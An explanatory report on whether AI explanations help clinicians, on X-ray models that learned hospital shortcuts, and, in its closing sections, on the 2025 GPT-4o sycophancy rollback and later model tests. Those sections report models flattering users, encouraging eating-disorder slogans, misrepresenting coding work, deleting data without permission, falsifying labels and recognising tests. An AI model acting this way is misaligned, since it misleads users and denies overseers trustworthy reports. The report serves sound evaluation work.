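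The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The AI was more accurate than in 2024, and it showed only the sign it was most confident about instead of every sign it detected. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for each image. However, they all saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors seldom remember individual medical images.

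Heat maps added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy in an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024), which Ud Din and colleagues describe. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their answers because of it were incorrect.

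### Three formats of language-model advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a medical journal's picture quiz, but the radiologists had to write a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. About a quarter worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. GPT-4 was already an old model when the experiment ran in late 2025.

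| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

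The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

The ranked list was meant to make doctors consider alternatives, but those who saw it were the most likely to follow GPT-4 when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format with a clear benefit. Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped radiologists check GPT-4's logic and catch its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did follow wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The reasoning made more difference when GPT-4 was right. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91–94% of the time with the reasoning and 81–90% of the time without it.

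Some of the benefit may also have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The advantage of written reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. This comparison left out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it does not prove that the reasoning was useless.

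GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. On these cases, the radiologists would have scored higher by trusting it more, even if they could not spot its mistakes.

### When the AI is wrong

An explanation can improve average accuracy just by making doctors agree with the AI more often. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. An explanation increases the doctors' agreement by *d*, equally for right and wrong advice. The doctors gain a × d correct diagnoses and lose (1 − a) × d:

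Change in accuracy = a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

If an explanation raises doctors' agreement with the AI by 10 percentage points and the AI is right in 80% of cases, accuracy improves by 6 points, even though the doctors are no better at spotting errors and now accept more of them. If the AI is right in only 40% of cases, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 2 points.

An experiment on explanations has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately, because more trust can only help when all the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice its participants received was correct.

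Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how a faulty model affects diagnosis. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases had no AI predictions. In six others, participants saw an AI's predictions, and about half of the participants also saw an explanation on the X-ray image. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of these six cases.

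Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes that Jabbour and colleagues report from this baseline give the following accuracies:

| | AI's prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost because of the biased model, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have helped somewhat, but they did not make the biased model safe to use. Even at the favourable end of the estimates, clinicians who saw explanations did about 5 points worse than they had done without AI.

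According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanation images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so anyone who understood them could see the AI's faults. An explanation can therefore show that an AI relied on an irrelevant feature without making the doctor reject its diagnosis.

In the 2025 melanoma experiment, eye tracking showed that dermatologists who saw explanations fixed their gaze on an image about 23 times when they disagreed with the AI and 17 times when they agreed. They looked more closely at cases they already doubted, so they may have examined a wrong but plausible diagnosis less carefully. Ud Din and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study (Nagendran and colleagues, 2024) in which doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than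 when it was safe.

Other experiments also give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. In one described in the same review, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped them catch errors.

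### Trust and accuracy across many studies

Results vary a great deal between experiments, so pooled results are a better guide to the average effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments in which 7,706 people did classification tasks with an AI's help, with or without explanations. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them about 52.5% of the time, where 50% means no effect.

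Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, researchers left out many participants' results or did not explain how they had assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, people who had an AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI. Most of the benefit of explainable systems therefore seems to come from their predictions.

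Explanations are also only weakly linked to trust. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. They call this "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they give later, where a moderate correlation starts at 0.3. Explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation), and the correlation does not show whether explanations caused the trust.

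Atf and Lewis distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. If the system is unreliable, an explanation should lower trust in it. A developer who judges explanations by how much trust they create would count that as a failure.

Much of the research judges explanations by whether they increase clinicians' trust, which is a poor measure of success. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which 33 measured trust directly, and 24 of those reported that explanations increased it. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of the six found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Clinicians' own opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. In a study of six types of AI output, 27 eye specialists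 often understood less than they thought.

### Designs that make doctors check

Defenders of explainability can reply that most of these disappointing results come from heat maps, which doctors can glance at without thinking. Ud Din and colleagues find more promise in explanations that make doctors compare alternatives. In one experiment, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single verdict. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. In another, 16 readers saw similar past cases, a design its inventors call "frictional" because it slows the reader down. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% without signs of complacency. These are the two studies in the review that found a safety benefit, and both were designed to reduce over-reliance.

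Explanations in medical terms may also work better than heat maps. Ten radiologists who looked for prostate tumours on MRI scans said heat maps and similar explanations were hard to understand and often marked the wrong place. In a separate study of the same task, seven radiologists scored the scans more accurately with an interactive system that explained its findings through medical concepts.

In a larger experiment, 118 people understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two kinds of heat map. The participants were not medical experts, though, and their greater trust does not show that they could recognise the AI's mistakes.

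Showing doctors how certain the AI is may also help. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, tested this on suspicious findings in breast scans. A heat map alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but a heat map with the AI's certainty level raised it by 2.8%. The certainty level also had the most influence on whether they changed a diagnosis. Showing it could help doctors trust the AI more when it is more likely to be right, provided that the AI is well calibrated. If the AI is wrong but highly certain, showing its certainty could make over-reliance worse. The study had only four participants. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians did not trust the AI less when they were shown that it was uncertain.

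Better designs could plausibly help, but the evidence comes from small studies. Haag found no significant difference between lists of influential features, counterfactuals and similar examples, which suggests that no form is best for every task. More detail doesn't always help either, as 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer understood increasingly elaborate explanations less and made more mistakes with them than with the simplest version of the AI.

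Designers also have to decide when to show the advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on family doctors in which suggestions improved diagnoses if they came before the doctor formed an opinion, but made little difference afterwards. Early advice may therefore help the most when it is right, but it may also do the most harm when it is wrong, because the doctor has no opinion of their own to compare it with.

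Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review used AI explanations during real or nearly real patient care. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw an accurate model's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients, but did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, found that explanations shown during ultrasound scans helped doctors grade narrowed neck arteries more accurately. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients became healthier.

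## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Engineers can also use explanations to check, before any doctor sees a model, whether it relies on shortcuts that work only in the training data. Medical images contain many such shortcuts because hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in different places and on different machines from other patients.

### How a model learns a shortcut

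Suppose a hospital X-rays 500 patients on its wards with a portable machine and 500 in its outpatient clinic with a fixed one. Pneumonia affects 450 of the ward patients and 50 of the clinic patients. The portable machine prints "portable" in the corner of each picture.

At the start of training, the model gives each picture an arbitrary score. For each picture, the training procedure compares the score with the correct answer and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The printed word always looks the same, and nine in ten patients whose pictures contain it have pneumonia, so most adjustments strengthen the link between the word and the disease. Pneumonia itself is harder to learn because it appears as a cloudy patch that varies in size, shape and position. Once the model can score most pictures correctly from the word, few errors remain to make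 it learn the signs of disease in the lungs.

A model that relied only on the word would do badly at a second hospital that used both machines for sick and healthy patients alike:

| | Patients | With pneumonia | Model's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, portable machine | 500 | 450 | Pneumonia | 450 |
| Training hospital, fixed machine | 500 | 50 | No pneumonia | 450 |
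| Second hospital, portable machine | 500 | 250 | Pneumonia | 250 |
| Second hospital, fixed machine | 500 | 250 | No pneumonia | 250 |

Its accuracy is 90% at the training hospital and 50% at the second, no better than chance. A test on new patients from the training hospital would not reveal the problem, because their X-rays carry the same word. In that test, the shortcut would score higher than a model that examined the lungs and was right 80% of the time at both hospitals.

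### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

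Even the combined AUC of 0.931 was misleading. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined figure was higher because AUC compares every ill patient with every healthy one. In many of these pairs, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so the model could rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients had an AUC of 0.861.

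A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but cropping these out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

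A network could also distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without a mistake. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images, after the network had used it.

A model that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use that ability to diagnose pneumonia. To find out whether it does, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the two systems.

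| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did in the internal test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure, 0.641, runs from 0.55 to 0.73. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases as pneumonia when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. That could explain part of the first model's poor result in Indiana, but it cannot easily explain the pattern in the table, because all five sets used the same labelling methods.

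### COVID-19 models with near-perfect scores

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The usual training data combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, with NIH X-rays of people who were healthy or had other illnesses. Every difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between images with and without COVID-19.

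The rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Since 0.5 is chance, it lost about half of its advantage over chance. A model trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on outside images, even though its positive and negative training cases came from the same region. Its AUC was 0.995 on images from its own sources and 0.70 on the original set.

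Heat maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test whether these features affected the model's predictions, the researchers edited the images. When they pasted the marker from a COVID-19 image onto an image from a patient without the disease, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

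The researchers also trained networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but often added or removed markers too. The original models usually changed their diagnosis when given the altered images. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease.

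### How a gradient heat map works

A gradient heat map shows how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel. The software first runs the image through the network to get a score S for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia. For each pixel, it then calculates how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

Importance of pixel i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 such values. A network is a chain of simple calculations, so the software can work backwards through them from the score and find all the gradients in one pass, without changing the pixels one by one. It then colours the pixels with the largest gradients most strongly, often ignoring whether brightening them would raise or lower the score.

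Suppose a very simple model scores an image from two pixels, one in the marker (m) and one in the lung (c):

S = 5m + 0.5c

The gradient is 5 for the marker and 0.5 for the lung, so the map colours the marker ten times as strongly. In this model the gradients are the same for every image, but in a neural network they vary between images.

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If a marker has already made the model almost certain, making it slightly brighter barely affects the score, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the marker might reverse the diagnosis. A method called Integrated Gradients addresses this by gradually turning a blank image into the real one and averaging the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's total change in brightness. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that starts from many real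 images instead of a blank one.

### Whether heat maps reveal shortcuts

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a useful heat map should have changed completely. Maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer, did change, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same.

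The values in the Integrated Gradients maps changed after the researchers randomised several of the model's layers, but people could still make out the bird from a test photograph in the maps. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without any training. A map that outlined the lungs would look sensible to a radiologist regardless of how the model reached its answer.

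In a second test, the researchers shuffled the correct answers before training, so that the network could only memorise them. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the images. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. In modified tests, where the model had to pick out one of several objects, both plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed.

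Passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the model. An engineer also needs to know whether the map would reveal an unsuspected shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained models to estimate bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images made it classify more than 85% of them as pre-puberty.

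When images contained the tag, heat maps from the faulty model usually highlighted it, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could confirm the problem. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model did not rely on it, so the engineer could wrongly reject a good model. On images without the tag, the maps showed no clear sign of a problem. The faulty model's maps differed somewhat from the sound model's, but an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare them with. All the heat map methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag.

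The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median score of 4. Those who saw heat maps were more cautious and gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only one group rejected the model, with a median of 2. People in that group had been warned and used a method that measures how much the output depends on a feature the user names.

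*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also used heat maps to find real faults, but they already had reason to suspect the markers and confirmed this by editing the images. Heat maps are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for declaring a model safe.

### The asthma rule and models readable by design

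In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes abandoning such explanations for high-stakes decisions and building models that people can read. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. In one example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog, so they cannot explain why a model would choose one label over the other.

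*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. But a system that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

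The pattern was real, but treatment had caused it. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The patients may also have sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. If nearly all the asthma patients go to intensive care, asthma looks protective in the records. A hospital that used the model to send them home would remove the care that had lowered their death rate.

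The researchers could have corrected the asthma rule in the neural networks, but feared that the networks had learned similar rules that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model could be more accurate than logistic regression. They used an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

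log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can inspect to see how one feature, such as age, changes the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination. The left side is the log odds, which the model converts back into a probability.

A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which gives −1.85, or a risk of 13.6%. If asthma subtracted 0.3 (an invented figure), the total would be −2.15 and the risk 10.4%, close to that of an average patient. A doctor who saw the asthma curve could set it to zero, which would return the risk to 13.6%, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

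On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, the additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model roughly matched them. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason, so the earlier fear of other hidden rules was probably justified.

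Readable models do not distinguish causes from correlations, and people still need medical knowledge to recognise a dangerous curve. If developers delete the asthma column and retrain the model, related features such as wheezing may take over some of the asthma effect. Editing the curve after training is safer, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool that lets users do this by hand.

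### Whether readable models work on images

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and readable results helped the team find errors in the data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program used by US courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

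Images are harder because the same pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in another, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) claims only that additive models are competitive on data with a moderate number of meaningful features. A network could first measure such features in the image, for example the size of a cloudy patch, and pass them to an additive model, but the network might use shortcuts to measure them. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks are much more accurate on images but believes developers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy.

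Readable models may lose less accuracy than internal tests suggest. On those tests, a readable model that cannot use the hospital as a clue will score worse than a model that can, even if it is better at recognising the disease. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, removing the link between hospital and diagnosis cut the internal AUC from 0.899 to 0.739 but raised the AUC in Indiana from 0.641 to 0.732. But making a model simpler does not by itself remove shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including logistic regression on features extracted by a network, and found that the performance of these models dropped just as much at new hospitals.

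### Outside tests and better training data

Testing a model at other hospitals can expose a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several types of neural network on four public collections of X-rays. The best model for each collection had an AUC between 0.848 and 0.944 on images from that collection, but performance fell substantially on the others. A measure that combines PPV and sensitivity fell the most, by up to 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure also depends on how common each disease is, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

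A model can also pass an outside test by using a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the original hospitals and new ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and appear to detect the disease. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead. It could do well on old records at every hospital that tests it, then miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

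Better training data can prevent some shortcuts. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek recommend having every hospital in a study supply images both with and without the disease. More images from the same sources may not help, because they may contain the same shortcut.

Developers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one type of shortcut. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method finds only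 shortcuts that someone has built a detector for.

Some COVID-19 models have held up at new hospitals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the original source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. These scores are much lower than the 0.99 of the models that used shortcuts, but hospitals could have relied more on the lower scores. The model still missed about half of the COVID-19 cases at its fixed threshold.

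Another approach is to edit the images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a system that makes realistic changes to real X-rays so developers can check whether a model's diagnosis changes when it should. Its results suggest that models trained to detect several diseases at once may use signs of one disease as evidence for another, because the diseases often occur together.

### Shortcuts in medical foundation models

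Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that they can adapt to many tasks, but this has not eliminated shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested how a model that handles both text and images separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays. Wiring, such as pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors, was among the features the model relied on most. Doctors attach monitors to patients they are already worried about, so the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicions, much as Epic's first sepsis model did when it counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis.

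*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks used cues that, unlike wires, are not obvious to humans, including traces of a patient's age, sex or race. An engineer might not recognise such a cue even if a heat map highlighted the right place.

Developers can adapt a foundation model to depend less on the scanner or hospital, but removing all such information may do harm. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that the hospital can be linked to how common or severe a disease is, which may be medically relevant. The review adds that a model whose internal features reveal the hospital does not necessarily use that information to make diagnoses. To find out whether it does, developers have to change the suspected cue and see whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with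 the markers.

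## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began agreeing with users so readily that the company withdrew the update within days. Developers can check a model's reading of a chest X-ray against the correct diagnosis, but many questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer, so its developers rely partly on whether users like the replies. Flattery can then become a shortcut, as the hospital's markers did for the X-ray models.

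Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example with overly flattering or agreeable replies. Besides flattering users, the updated model fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When a user posed as someone with an eating disorder, ChatGPT wrote encouraging slogans about hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

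### From training to rollback

OpenAI starts each update with a model already trained on a huge amount of text, and trains it further on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

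The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. The company released the update because of its good scores, despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong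 call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How small rewards add up

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The model can write a candid reply or a flattering one, and three signals score each reply from 0 to 10. The numbers and the third signal are invented.

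| Signal | Weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal (accuracy and helpfulness) | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Users' ratings | 0.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Fit with the user's remembered opinions | 0.3 | 5 | 8 |

The total reward R is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. One common form of reinforcement learning also penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. If both replies were equally likely at the start, the share of flattering replies after training is:

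Share = 1 / (1 + e^((R_candid − R_flattering) / β))

The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. With β = 0.5, the results are:

| Signals in use | R, candid | R, flattering | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2% |
| Main signal and ratings | 9.5 | 8.7 | 17% |
| Main signal and remembered opinions | 9.5 | 8.4 | 10% |
| All three | 11.0 | 11.1 | 55% |

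The candid reply stays well ahead when only one of the new signals is added, but adding both makes flattering replies more common than candid ones. This happens even though each new signal has less than a third of the main signal's weight.

A mathematics test would not reveal the change. If a correct solution scores 10 on the main signal and a wrong one scores 2, the new signals cannot close the 8-point gap, because together they add at most 6 points. A trial with users would be misleading, because OpenAI measures ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, and the extra flattery would look like an improvement.

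OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, because a user can rate a reply in a second and may not find out for a year that the business plan it praised was bad.

### Tests for sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before every release. Its later models did better on at least one such test. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a Wizwand leaderboard where lower scores are better, lists GPT-4o at 14.5, the standard version of GPT-5 at 5.2 and its reasoning version at 4. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of the companies' announcements.

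Progress on one test may not carry over to another. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists a sycophancy rate of 53% for GPT-5.2 in April 2026 and 34% for the older GPT-4o. The rate was 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 16% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A leaderboard based on 100 items is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models flatter less.

In 2025 OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, but by 2026 the company was also testing related behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September, includes tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into unhealthy dependence over long conversations. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra broke the rules less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

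The card also covers deception about the model's own work, which resembles sycophancy when the model tells the user that a task went well and it did not. In coding tasks chosen to provoke such deception, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

Tests like these still depend on someone thinking of the problem first. To avoid relying on invented requests, OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had both models write a new final turn for each. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and 73 of Sol's. But the monitor sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories and could still miss a fault that fits none of them.

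A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the rate was 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

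### The model's written reasoning

GPT-4o answered directly, but many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. If that text is faithful, meaning it reports what influenced the answer, a developer could read it to find out why a model praised a bad plan.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

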